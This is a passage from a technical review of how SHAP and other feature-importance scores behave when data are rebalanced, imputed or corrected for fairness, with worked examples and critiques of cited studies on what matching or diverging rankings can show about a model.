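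The profiles have the opposite weakness. The team measured the standard deviation of the gap between two curves, so that a curve shifted straight up or down would count as unchanged. But a constant shift in log-odds is not a constant shift in probability. If a feature raises the predicted risk from 1 to 10 percent, multiplying the odds by nine means it raises the risk from 8 to 50 percent. The gap between the curves grows from 7 points to 40, although the feature has the same effect on the log-odds. If the profiles showed probabilities, as they usually do, this may partly explain why every balancing method changed the logistic regressions substantially. It would also fit the team's simulations, in which the changes grew as the classes became more unequal.

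Comparing SHAP values on the log-odds scale can therefore miss a change that matters to the bank. If probability curves are compared instead, the model can appear to behave differently when only the class proportions have changed. Anyone who rebalances data should state the output scale and report calibration along with the agreement between feature importances.

### Making agreement the target

Tyrovolas, Sofotasios and colleagues (2026), in *K-IPO*, treat a changed ranking as a fault to prevent. Their method wraps around any generator of synthetic rows:

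1. Rank the features on the original data.
2. Generate a batch of rare-class rows, add it provisionally and rank the features again.
3. Keep the batch if Kendall's tau between the two rankings is above a chosen threshold. Otherwise split it and try the pieces.
4. Continue until there are enough rows.

An analyst can also require the top few features to stay the same, or to keep the same order. The method needs a generator that produces enough acceptable rows. With a threshold of 0.7, SMOTE did so on all 20 test datasets, while TabDDPM, a diffusion model for tabular data, failed on 11.

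K-IPO had the best or joint best tau on all 20 datasets when compared with five ordinary generators. This result was almost guaranteed, because K-IPO discards any batch that lowers tau too far. A high tau after this filtering shows that the filter worked, but it is no longer evidence that the synthetic rows are good.

Tyrovolas and colleagues rank features by the ANOVA F-score, which compares a feature's variation between classes with its variation within them. The score is computed one column at a time, without a model, so it cannot detect changes in how features relate to each other. Suppose someone shuffles each column separately among the bank's defaulters, so that one person's income ends up beside another's debt. Each column still has the same average and variance within the class. Adding these scrambled defaulters to the data therefore gives exactly the same F-scores as adding copies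 of the real ones, and K-IPO would accept both or reject both. A model trained on the scrambled rows could learn that income and debt are unrelated among people who default.

The original ranking may not be worth preserving either. One of the datasets, of car evaluations, has only 65 rows in its rare class, so the order of two features there could be due to sampling chance, and the filter would still preserve it.

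A fair test needs a measure that played no part in the selection. The team computed a second score, the overlap between the trained models' top features and those chosen by seven other ranking methods, and K-IPO came first on 15 datasets. But they had used this same score to help set K-IPO's thresholds for each dataset, while the competing generators kept their default settings. Preserving the F-score ranking also did not always preserve the models' explanations. On the rl dataset, K-IPO had a higher tau than TabDDPM (0.84 versus 0.36) but a lower overlap (0.67 versus 0.77).

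### Filling gaps with the average

Imputation replaces missing values with estimates, and the simplest estimate is the column's average. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, prove what this does to SHAP in a linear regression with one feature. Fill the gaps in both the training and test data with the average of the observed training values. If $z'_j$ is the filled-in value for test case $j$ and there are $m$ test cases, the feature's global importance is

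$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl|\phi'(z'_j)\bigr| = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\ \text{observed}}\bigl|\phi'(z'_j)\bigr|$$

The sum on the right leaves out cases with a missing value, but the divisor still includes them. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and the training average. Filling in missing values with the average leaves that average unchanged, so this difference is zero for an imputed case, and so is the SHAP value.

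A least-squares model that predicts the scores of the bank's four applicants from age alone has a weight of 3.68 on age. The average age is 40.

| Applicant | Age | SHAP value | SHAP value if A's and B's ages are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | −55.2 | 0 |
| B | 35 | −18.4 | 0 |
| C | 45 | +18.4 | +18.4 |
| D | 55 | +55.2 | +55.2 |
| Mean absolute value | | 36.8 | 18.4 |

The score for age halves, although the model and the relationship between age and the outcome have not changed. Each zero is also an accurate explanation, because the model has no information about that applicant's age. An analyst can calculate this drop in advance, because when values go missing at random, a linear feature loses on average the same share of its importance as of its values. In the bank's original model, age scores 20 and income 18, so income would be expected to rank first once more than 10 percent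 of ages were missing from the rows being explained.

Random gaps in the training data, when filled with the average, make the fitted weight less certain without systematically raising it. Vo and colleagues suggest that filling gaps can raise the weight because it shrinks the variance by which least squares divides, but it also shrinks the covariance in the numerator. An imputed row lies exactly at the average, so it adds nothing to the sums behind either quantity, and the fitted weight is the one that the complete rows alone would give. If D's age is missing from training, the weight rises from 3.68 to 3.80, and if B's is missing, it falls to 3.63.

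The theorem covers a single feature, but when several features are correlated, imputing one can also shift weight to the others. When the team deleted 20 percent of the values in a dataset of California house prices, median income replaced latitude as the top feature under all six imputation methods they tried. Latitude and longitude are strongly correlated in California, which may be why their weights changed so easily.

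Accurate predictions did not guarantee explanations similar to the original ones. At that 20 percent level, missForest, which fills gaps using random forests, had the lowest prediction error, but a method based on the normal distribution gave SHAP values closer to those from the original data. The comparison is sound because the same kind of linear regression was used with every imputation method.

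The paper's warning about XGBoost is less well supported. XGBoost accepts missing values directly, and its SHAP values differed most from the reference. But according to the experimental set-up, the reference was a linear regression, so the comparison changed both the type of model and the handling of missing values. On the Californian house prices, the difference barely changed, from 0.354 with 20 percent of values deleted to 0.346 with 80 percent, which suggests that the type of model was the main cause there. On a diabetes dataset, it rose from 0.063 to 0.224 over the same range, so the missing values clearly mattered too, but the comparison cannot show how much of the difference they caused.

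### Missing values in a dementia score

Values seldom go missing at random in medical records, and a model may learn from which values are missing. Kavaklı and Tek (2026), in *ITU-DESC*, built a dementia risk score from 38 features of about 500,000 people in the UK Biobank. For 37 of the features, people who later developed dementia were more likely to have a missing value. Dementia incidence was 1.76 percent among people with no missing values and 3.61 percent among those with three or four.

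A model could use these gaps to predict dementia in this cohort and then fail in a clinic that records data differently. To prevent this, Kavaklı and Tek filled each gap with a value drawn at random from other participants, so that the model could not distinguish filled values from recorded ones. To test whether the importance ranking depended on this choice, they refitted the model with the gaps left in, using the built-in missing-value handling of CatBoost, a gradient boosting library. The same features appeared at the top and bottom of the ranking.

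This is a good use of the comparison because it addresses a specific doubt about the published ranking and changes only the treatment of missing values. An exact match was unlikely because filling gaps can lower a feature's importance. With a single linear feature and values missing at random, filling the gaps with values drawn at random from other participants lowers global importance by the share missing, as does filling them with the average. Filling with the average leaves most people's SHAP values unchanged and sets the rest to zero, while random filling shrinks everyone's and bases some people's explanations on another person's value. About 18 percent of participants had no recorded status for the gene variant APOE ε4, so its importance could reasonably rise when the gaps are left in. The agreement supports statements about the leading predictors, such as age, but not about the exact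 order of those in the middle of the ranking.

The check also came after feature selection, in which Kavaklı and Tek used randomly filled data to choose 38 features from nearly 8,000 candidates, keeping those selected in at least eight of ten random fills. A feature useful mainly because of which values were missing would probably have been dropped before the two rankings were compared. The ten fills do give some idea of the noise from imputation alone, since between 40 and 59 features were selected in each fill but only 29 were selected in all ten.

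### When the ranking ought to change

An analyst who corrects a model for bias may want it to stop relying on the features that caused the bias. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, compared SHAP rankings before and after bias correction. Their datasets covered urinary infections in young children (seven features), reoffending (COMPAS, nine features) and major bleeding in patients taking anticoagulants (210 features). They constrained the training rather than changing the data, so that the model's true and false positive rates would be similar for Black and non-Black people.

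The correction narrowed the large gaps in error rates between groups, as intended. On the infection data, the gap fell from 0.29–0.54, depending on the model, to 0.03–0.16. On COMPAS, it fell from at least 0.31 to at most 0.07. The bleeding models had small gaps to begin with. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the feature importance rankings before and after the correction.

| Model | Group | Infection | Reoffending | Bleeding |
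|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | All | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| | Black | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| | Non-Black | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Random forest | All | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| | Black | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| | Non-Black | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| XGBoost | All | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| | Black | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| | Non-Black | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Neural network | All | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
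| | Black | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| | Non-Black | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Logistic regression's feature ranking changed least and the neural network's changed most. With seven features, a correlation of 0.96 means that two adjacent features swapped places, so several of these differences are small. Anderson and Visweswaran tested whether each correlation differed from zero, which cannot show whether a ranking stayed the same. They also report no correlations between repeated runs without the correction, so some of the neural network's instability may come from retraining.

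The lowest correlations came from the neural network for infections, which detected about 1 percent of cases after the correction, down from 52 percent. A model that almost never predicts an infection has similar error rates for every group, so its new feature ranking is not evidence that it diagnoses children more fairly.

Even when a corrected model still works, the correlation does not show whether the importance of the right features changed. Race was one of the seven features in the infection data, and its importance may not fall after correction. If a model detects 80 percent of infections in one racial group and 60 percent in another, it can close the gap by using a lower threshold for the second group, which requires using race. An analyst who wants race to matter less has to check its importance score directly, and may need a different fairness constraint.

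The separate figures for each group also need careful interpretation. In a linear model that codes race as 0 or 1, the size of the SHAP value for a person's race depends on how common that person's group is. If 20 percent of people are Black, the value is four times as large for them as for everyone else, whatever weight the model gives race. A change in that weight can therefore move race several places in one group's ranking without moving it in the other's.

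## What matching scores can and cannot show about a model

Two models may behave differently even if the rankings from the original and transformed data agree as closely as those from repeat runs. An importance score reduces everything a model does with a feature to one number, and very different models can produce the same numbers. Models with matching scores can also differ in properties the scores don't measure, such as calibration, which SMOTE worsened while barely changing the ranking. Conversely, two models that give every applicant the same prediction can have different scores.

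### Equal scores, opposite effects

Suppose two independent features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each equal −1 in half the rows and +1 in the other half. The model trained on the original data predicts $2x_1 + x_2$, and the model trained on the transformed data predicts $-2x_1 + x_2$. We call them the rising and falling models because of how their predictions change as $x_1$ increases.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Rising model | Falling model | SHAP for $x_1$, rising | SHAP for $x_1$, falling |
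|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | +2 | −2 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 3 | −2 | +2 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | 1 | −2 | +2 |

In both models the mean absolute SHAP value is 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so any measure of agreement between the global scores is at its maximum. Averaging the signed values doesn't distinguish the models either, because both averages are zero. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of SHAP values is also zero, and the predictions have the same distribution.

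Comparing the models row by row shows the difference. Their predictions have a correlation of −0.6, and the SHAP values for $x_1$ have opposite signs in every row. Synthetic data have no matching rows, but the analyst can run one set of rows through both models, or plot each feature's SHAP values against the feature's values. A plot is safer than a correlation between the two, which can miss a U-shaped effect that has turned upside down.

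A reversed sign can also be correct. If the transformation recoded homeowners from +1 to −1, the equivalent model is the one whose output falls as the recoded value rises, and it will make the same prediction for each person as the original model.

### Duplicate features

Suppose a bank records each applicant's declared income, $d$, and employer-verified income, $v$, each coded as −1 for low and +1 for high. If the two incomes agree for everyone in the bank's files, the models $2d$, $2v$ and $d + v$ make the same prediction for every applicant.

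| Model | Score, declared | Score, verified | Signed sum, high-income applicant | Prediction if $d = +1$ and $v = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2d$ | 2 | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| $2v$ | 0 | 2 | +2 | −2 |
| $d + v$ | 1 | 1 | +2 | 0 |

If training on the original data produces the model $2d$ and training on the transformed data produces $2v$, the importance ranking of $d$ and $v$ reverses even though no prediction has changed. Treating the two columns as one feature removes this false alarm, because the group scores 2 in every model.

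But grouping can hide a real difference, so the analyst should then vary the columns separately. The three models give different answers for an applicant who declares a high income but earns a low one. The bank's files contain no such applicant, so accuracy calculated from them can't show this difference. It matters if the columns can diverge later. Age in years and age in months can't, but declared and verified income will diverge as soon as applicants learn that exaggerating their income helps their application.

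### A bias that appears in both versions

An explainer with a fixed bias will show it on both datasets. MDI, for example, gives higher scores to features with many distinct values. A dataset might have four rows with outcomes 0, 0, 1 and 1, and two columns of pure noise. The coin column has two values, each appearing in two rows, while the ticket column has a different number in every row.

Neither the coin column nor the ticket column is related to the outcome. A tree can split the coin column in only one place, and that split separates the outcomes perfectly with probability 1/3 and otherwise removes none of the variance. It can split the ticket column in three places, and the best of these splits always removes at least a third of the variance. The tree therefore splits first on the ticket column in six cases out of nine and on the coin column in two, with a tie in the other.

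Mean decrease in impurity (MDI) is biased toward features with many distinct values, so an account number could rank high in both the original and transformed data and raise the measured agreement. The bias can also cause disagreement. Grouping ages into bands gives a tree fewer places to split, so the MDI for age may fall even if the exact ages never helped to predict anything.

The analyst can test for this bias by shuffling a copy of the suspect column, adding it to the data and retraining. The copy has the same values as the original column but no link to the outcome. If the copy scores about as high as the real column over several shuffles, the real column's rank is no evidence that the column matters. Each version of the dataset needs its own shuffled copy, so that banded ages are compared with shuffled banded ages.

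### True to the model or true to the data

The duplicate incomes also illustrate a long dispute about SHAP. The scores in the table above come from marginal SHAP, which fills in unknown features with values from background rows. Conditional SHAP instead averages predictions over applicants who share the known values. Knowing either income then determines the other, so the expected prediction for a high-income applicant is 2 whichever income is known first.

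| Model | Marginal SHAP, declared and verified | Conditional SHAP, declared and verified |
|---|---|---|
| $2d$ | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| $2v$ | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| $d + v$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Conditional SHAP can't distinguish the three models because it only averages predictions for rows that can occur in the data. Any two models that predict alike on those rows get identical values. Conversely, if the signed values match for every row and the average predictions match too, the sum rule implies that all the predictions match. So when both models use the same data, comparing their predictions shows everything that full agreement on conditional SHAP values would show, with less computation.

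Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that marginal and conditional SHAP suit different purposes. They used survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero, as it must for a feature the model never receives. Conditional SHAP gave it some importance and lowered the scores of the other features, because they are correlated with it. The conditional score is wrong about which inputs the model uses, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a model depends on race through other columns.

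If a linear model has two features with weights 2 and 3, both with unit variance and values one unit above average, marginal SHAP gives them scores of 2 and 3. For normally distributed features with correlation $\rho$, conditional SHAP gives $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$. As the correlation rises, credit shifts from the second feature to the first, and the conditional scores converge.

Chen and colleagues supported marginal SHAP with an experiment on loan data. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked the features for each applicant, and set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. Predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking than when they followed the conditional one. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model the marginal SHAP value is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average. The marginal ranking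 is still useful to refused applicants, who probably want to know what would lower their predicted risk, provided they can change one feature without changing the others.

One study tested conditional SHAP on gene activity in leukaemia patients. It simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and fitted a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one. But marginal SHAP did about as well when applied to an elastic net instead, which spreads weight over correlated features. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

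Critics of marginal SHAP object that it evaluates the model on combinations of values that never occur. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recounts that Aas, Jullum and Løland raised this objection in the context of risk management, where strongly correlated features can get implausibly large scores. Conditional SHAP has a practical drawback because it needs the distribution of the absent features given the known ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this distribution is usually unknown, so software has to estimate it.

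Conditional SHAP is awkward for comparing datasets because it depends on that distribution, so its scores can change even when the model does not. Suppose a synthetic copy of the bank's data loses the link between declared and verified income. Explaining the same model, $2d$, with that copy moves its conditional scores from 1 and 1 to 2 and 0.

Anyone judging a finished comparison therefore has to find out which version the analyst used. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP default to the marginal version. Packages such as shapr compute the conditional version but don't provide confidence intervals with established guarantees.

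Even without a model, "true to the data" can mean several things. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes how well a feature predicts alone, how much it adds once all the others are known, and its Shapley value, which is the average of what it adds over every order of adding features. If the outcome is exactly $2d$, its variance is 4. Each of the duplicate incomes then explains all 4 alone, adds 0 when it comes last, and has a Shapley value of 2.

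A Shapley score above zero therefore doesn't show that a feature is needed. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, which influences $X_3$, which influences the outcome. Once $X_3$ is known, the other two add nothing. But if $X_1$ and the noise added at each step all have a variance of 1, the Shapley scores of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6.

### Scores that depend on impossible rows

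Permutation importance has the same problem as marginal SHAP. Shuffling ages can produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, and the model must extrapolate to make a prediction for that row. For a linear regression fitted by least squares, the result is predictable. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) proves that shuffling a feature raises the average squared error by twice the feature's squared weight times its variance. For a more flexible model, predictions in regions without data depend largely on how the training algorithm tends to extrapolate, so two models can make the same predictions for every real person and still have different permutation scores.

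Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, describe a remedy that they had entered in a 2024 paper competition. For each feature, it works as follows:

1. Convert every column to a normal distribution by matching quantiles.
2. Predict the feature from all the others and keep the residuals, the parts the prediction misses.
3. Shuffle the residuals between rows and add them back to the predictions.
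4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

The shuffled values stay within the feature's range and close to what the person's other features imply. If a joint normal distribution fully describes the dependence between features after step 1 (a Gaussian copula), the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones. Borgonovo and colleagues also tried replacing steps 2 and 3 with knockoffs, which are artificial columns with correlations similar to those of the real ones.

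One test of the method used a known function of ten features, five of which have a weight of 1. When two of those five have a correlation of 0.9, the target score for each falls from 0.167 to 0.033. With ordinary shuffling, the pair's scores stayed near 0.167 for a linear model and a neural network, and rose for a random forest. With restricted shuffling, the scores came close to 0.033 for the linear model and the neural network, but varied more for the forest.

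Whether 0.167 is an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. The weights are still 1, so a linear model that has learned them responds to each feature in the pair as strongly as before. The lower figure measures the information that each feature supplies and the other does not. For the duplicate income columns, the residuals are all zero, so shuffling the residuals changes nothing and both columns score zero, even in the model that uses only declared income.

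The method's value is clearer on the Boston Housing data, which cover 506 areas. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features that explained about 92 percent of the variance in the test prices. Ordinary shuffling of ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, gave an importance of about 220, which is more than the squared error of about 169 that guessing each price by picking another one at random would give. Restricted shuffling reduced the importance to 0.72, but the knockoff version left it at 54.

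SHAP had the same problem. For one home with a predicted price of 6 (in thousands of dollars), the tax rate had a SHAP value of 448, and the calculation included predictions of around −1,000. These values may accurately describe the fitted formula, but they describe its behaviour for inputs that match no real home. The random forest was much less affected because its predictions are averages of prices in its training data, so they can't fall outside the range of those prices.

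### How much accurate models can differ

The duplicate incomes are an extreme case of a general problem, which Fisher and colleagues made measurable. They define a model's reliance on a feature as the ratio between its average error after swapping the feature's values between rows and its error before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that the error doubles. Model class reliance is the range of this ratio over all models in a chosen class whose error is within $\epsilon$ of a reference model's:

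$$\Bigl[\min_{f \in R(\epsilon)} \mathrm{MR}(f),\ \max_{f \in R(\epsilon)} \mathrm{MR}(f)\Bigr]$$

Here $\mathrm{MR}(f)$ is the ratio for model $f$, and $R(\epsilon)$ is the set of accurate models. If the top of the range is low, no accurate model relies much on the feature, and if the bottom is high, every accurate model relies on it heavily.

Suppose the outcome is $2d$ plus noise with variance 1. Every model of the form $a\,d + (2-a)\,v$ is equally accurate, and its reliance on declared income is $1 + 2a^2$, which ranges from 1 to 9 if neither weight is negative. Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which swaps values only between people whose other features match. It equals 1 for all these models because declared income adds no information to verified income.

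They applied the method to COMPAS, the proprietary risk tool that the defendant dataset is named after. They couldn't inspect the tool, so they fitted flexible models to its violence scores for 3,373 people in Florida and kept the models whose error was within about 10 percent of the reference model's.

| Features | Reliance of the reference model | Range over accurate models | 95% interval for the range |
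|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Some accurate models ignored race and sex, and shuffling the two features would have raised any accurate model's squared error by at most 56 percent. Applying this range to COMPAS itself requires assuming that at least one of the accurate models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, counting any reliance COMPAS has through proxies missing from the data.

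In a retrained comparison, a wide range of reliance among good models makes both a match and a difference in scores weaker evidence. In a hypothetical case where reliance on age can be anything from 1 to 3, a drop from 2.8 to 1.2 after banding may only mean that training found a different good model. A match may only mean that the algorithm consistently makes the same arbitrary choice, such as using the earlier of two duplicate columns. If the range on the original data were instead 1.8 to 2.2, a reliance of 1.1 in an accurate model trained on banded ages would be good evidence that banding changed the relationship. The main obstacle is computing the range, a problem Fisher and colleagues solved for linear and kernel regressions but left open for neural networks.

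### What the impossibility theorems rule out

People often use SHAP to predict what a model will do if a feature changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that it can be useless for this. Take two lenders whose models use only income:

| Income | 30 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender P's score | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
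| Lender Q's score | 0 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The scores change linearly between these points, and the background data consist of one person who earns 30 and one who earns 70. For an applicant with an income of 50, the SHAP value is 10 − 0 = 10 for both lenders. But a small rise in income helps the applicant with P and hurts with Q. If P's scores at 30 and 70 were 20 instead of 0, the SHAP value would be −10, even though P's scores near an income of 50 would be the same.

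The general theorem covers any method that is complete, meaning the scores obey the sum rule, and linear in a limited sense. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score has to be what its own function would receive alone. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. Suppose a user looks at a feature's score and decides between two descriptions of the model near the case, such as "rising" and "falling". Let sensitivity and specificity be the guaranteed rates of correct decisions for models that fit each description. Then

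$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves equality, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee anything better.

The proof needs two assumptions. The background data must include values outside the neighbourhood of interest, as the incomes of 30 and 70 do. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and SHAP identifies the direction correctly for linear models.

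This is a worst-case result, and it might not hold for the models that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could identify if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature, for changes within 10 percent of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method was reliably better than chance on images.

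*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds an impossibility result for much simpler functions, where one group of correlated features is enough to make separate feature scores fail. It also proves that scores for whole groups can succeed.

Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes to a feature, and the analyst can query the model to test larger ones. If the model's output can't change faster than some known rate, any sizeable effect must extend over a stretch of the feature's range, so enough random queries will find it. In an example with ten features, about 20,000 queries detect a 1 percent change in output with over 90 percent sensitivity and no false alarms. A decision tree's output has no such limit on its rate of change, but its cut-offs are visible, so the analyst can test a value on each side of every cut-off.

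If the feature importance scores for the original and transformed data match, an analyst who cares about refused applicants should slightly raise each applicant's income in both models and compare the new predictions.

### Checking explanations against behaviour

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, published in June 2026, does this kind of checking systematically. Metamorphic testing is a software engineering method for cases where nobody knows the correct output but some relation between outputs should hold. The study used data on California house prices (20,640 rows, eight features) and red wine quality (1,599 rows, 11 features). It kept 16 of the 85 house-price models and 27 of the 85 wine models, selecting those with a squared error within 15 percent of the best for their dataset. It then shifted features by a fixed amount in 50 test rows.

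| Expected relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature moves the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If their top features differ, each model is more sensitive to its own than the other model is | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
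| Shifting features with scores near zero has no real effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Effects of the top two features are in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

On average, 26 to 33 percent of the features that an explainer had marked as irrelevant still changed the prediction or the explanation by more than the tolerance. A data owner who drops columns because they score low in both the original and transformed data could therefore remove information the model uses.

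Pairs of models with different top features matter most for comparing rankings. The models in these pairs usually did not differ in sensitivity the way their explanations implied. They did so about as often as they would have if the importance scores were random. A new top feature after a transformation is therefore weak evidence that the model works differently.

These rates do not measure how often the explainers were wrong because, according to the study, a violation isn't necessarily a failure. Even exact SHAP values can violate several of the relations. In the model $2x_1 + x_2$, with averages of zero, a case with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 1$ has SHAP values of 0.2 and 1. Shifting $x_1$ by 1 moves the prediction by 2, while shifting $x_2$ by 1 moves it by only 1. The test therefore ranks $x_1$ higher and SHAP ranks it lower, because the test measures a slope, while SHAP values also depend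 on how far a feature is from its average. A feature at exactly its average would look irrelevant to SHAP however heavily the model relied on it. LIME's coefficients are slopes, which may explain why it came closer to proportionality on the house prices.

The results also depend on the size of the shift, which can create unrealistic rows, and both datasets are small and simple.

### Direct tests of reliance

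An analyst who doubts the scores can test what a model relies on by changing its inputs, by removing features and retraining, or by planting a feature whose effect is known. The choice affects the answer. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports that current measures of faithfulness disagree with one another on tabular classification tasks. The duplicate incomes show why. Here is what four tests give for the model $2d$ when the outcome is exactly $2d$:

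| Test | Declared income | Verified income |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the column, increase in squared error | 8 | 0 |
| Shuffle only the residuals, increase in squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the column and retrain, increase in squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Keep only this column and retrain, squared error | 0 | 0 |

Only ordinary shuffling shows that the model ignores verified income, because it creates rows in which the two incomes disagree. A test restricted to realistic rows could not show this, since the models $2d$ and $2v$ give the same output on every such row.

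Changing inputs tests the model in use, but it can't separate the effect of losing a feature from the effect of the altered row being unusual. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025) found that removal tests sometimes rated a random explainer above one that matched the known answer. They instead fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts masked, then mask no more than that during the test. When they degraded explainers by known amounts, their method recovered the correct ranking better than earlier methods did. However, the fine-tuned copy may rely on different features from the original model.

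Removing features and retraining avoids strange rows because the new model learns from the reduced data, but it measures whether the remaining features can replace the removed ones. Fisher and colleagues note that the result compares two models and doesn't show how much either relies on the feature. In their COMPAS analysis, the model retrained without race and sex was slightly more accurate, with an error ratio of 0.94, but a model that already uses them could still rely on them.

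Retraining can also make a good explainer look bad. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute this to removing features in order from the highest score to the lowest. Features with large negative scores are often highly informative, but this order leaves them in the data, where the retrained model learns from them. Removing features by absolute score fixes this but leaves redundant features in place. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep only the top-ranked features. They fine-tune just the model's final layer, which can be about 100 times faster than full retraining. Keeping only the top-ranked features still can't identify which duplicate a model used, as the last row of the table shows.

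Zheng and colleagues warn of another information leak in tests that remove different features from each case. The pattern of removed features can itself reveal the outcome, so a retrained model may predict well by using that pattern.

Planting a feature provides a known answer. In the gene experiment, for example, Chen and colleagues knew which 40 genes determined the outcome. But a trained model may not learn that relationship, so a low score for a planted feature could result from a problem with either the explainer or the training.

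The analyst can avoid this ambiguity by planting the feature in the model instead, adding an independent random column $z$ to the data and $3z$ to every prediction. The correct SHAP value for $z$ is then three times $z$ minus its average, or $3(z - \bar{z})$, whatever the rest of the model does. A wrong value points to a problem with the explainer or its settings, but a correct value is less informative. A single additive, uncorrelated feature is about the easiest case to explain, while the bank's real columns are correlated and may interact.
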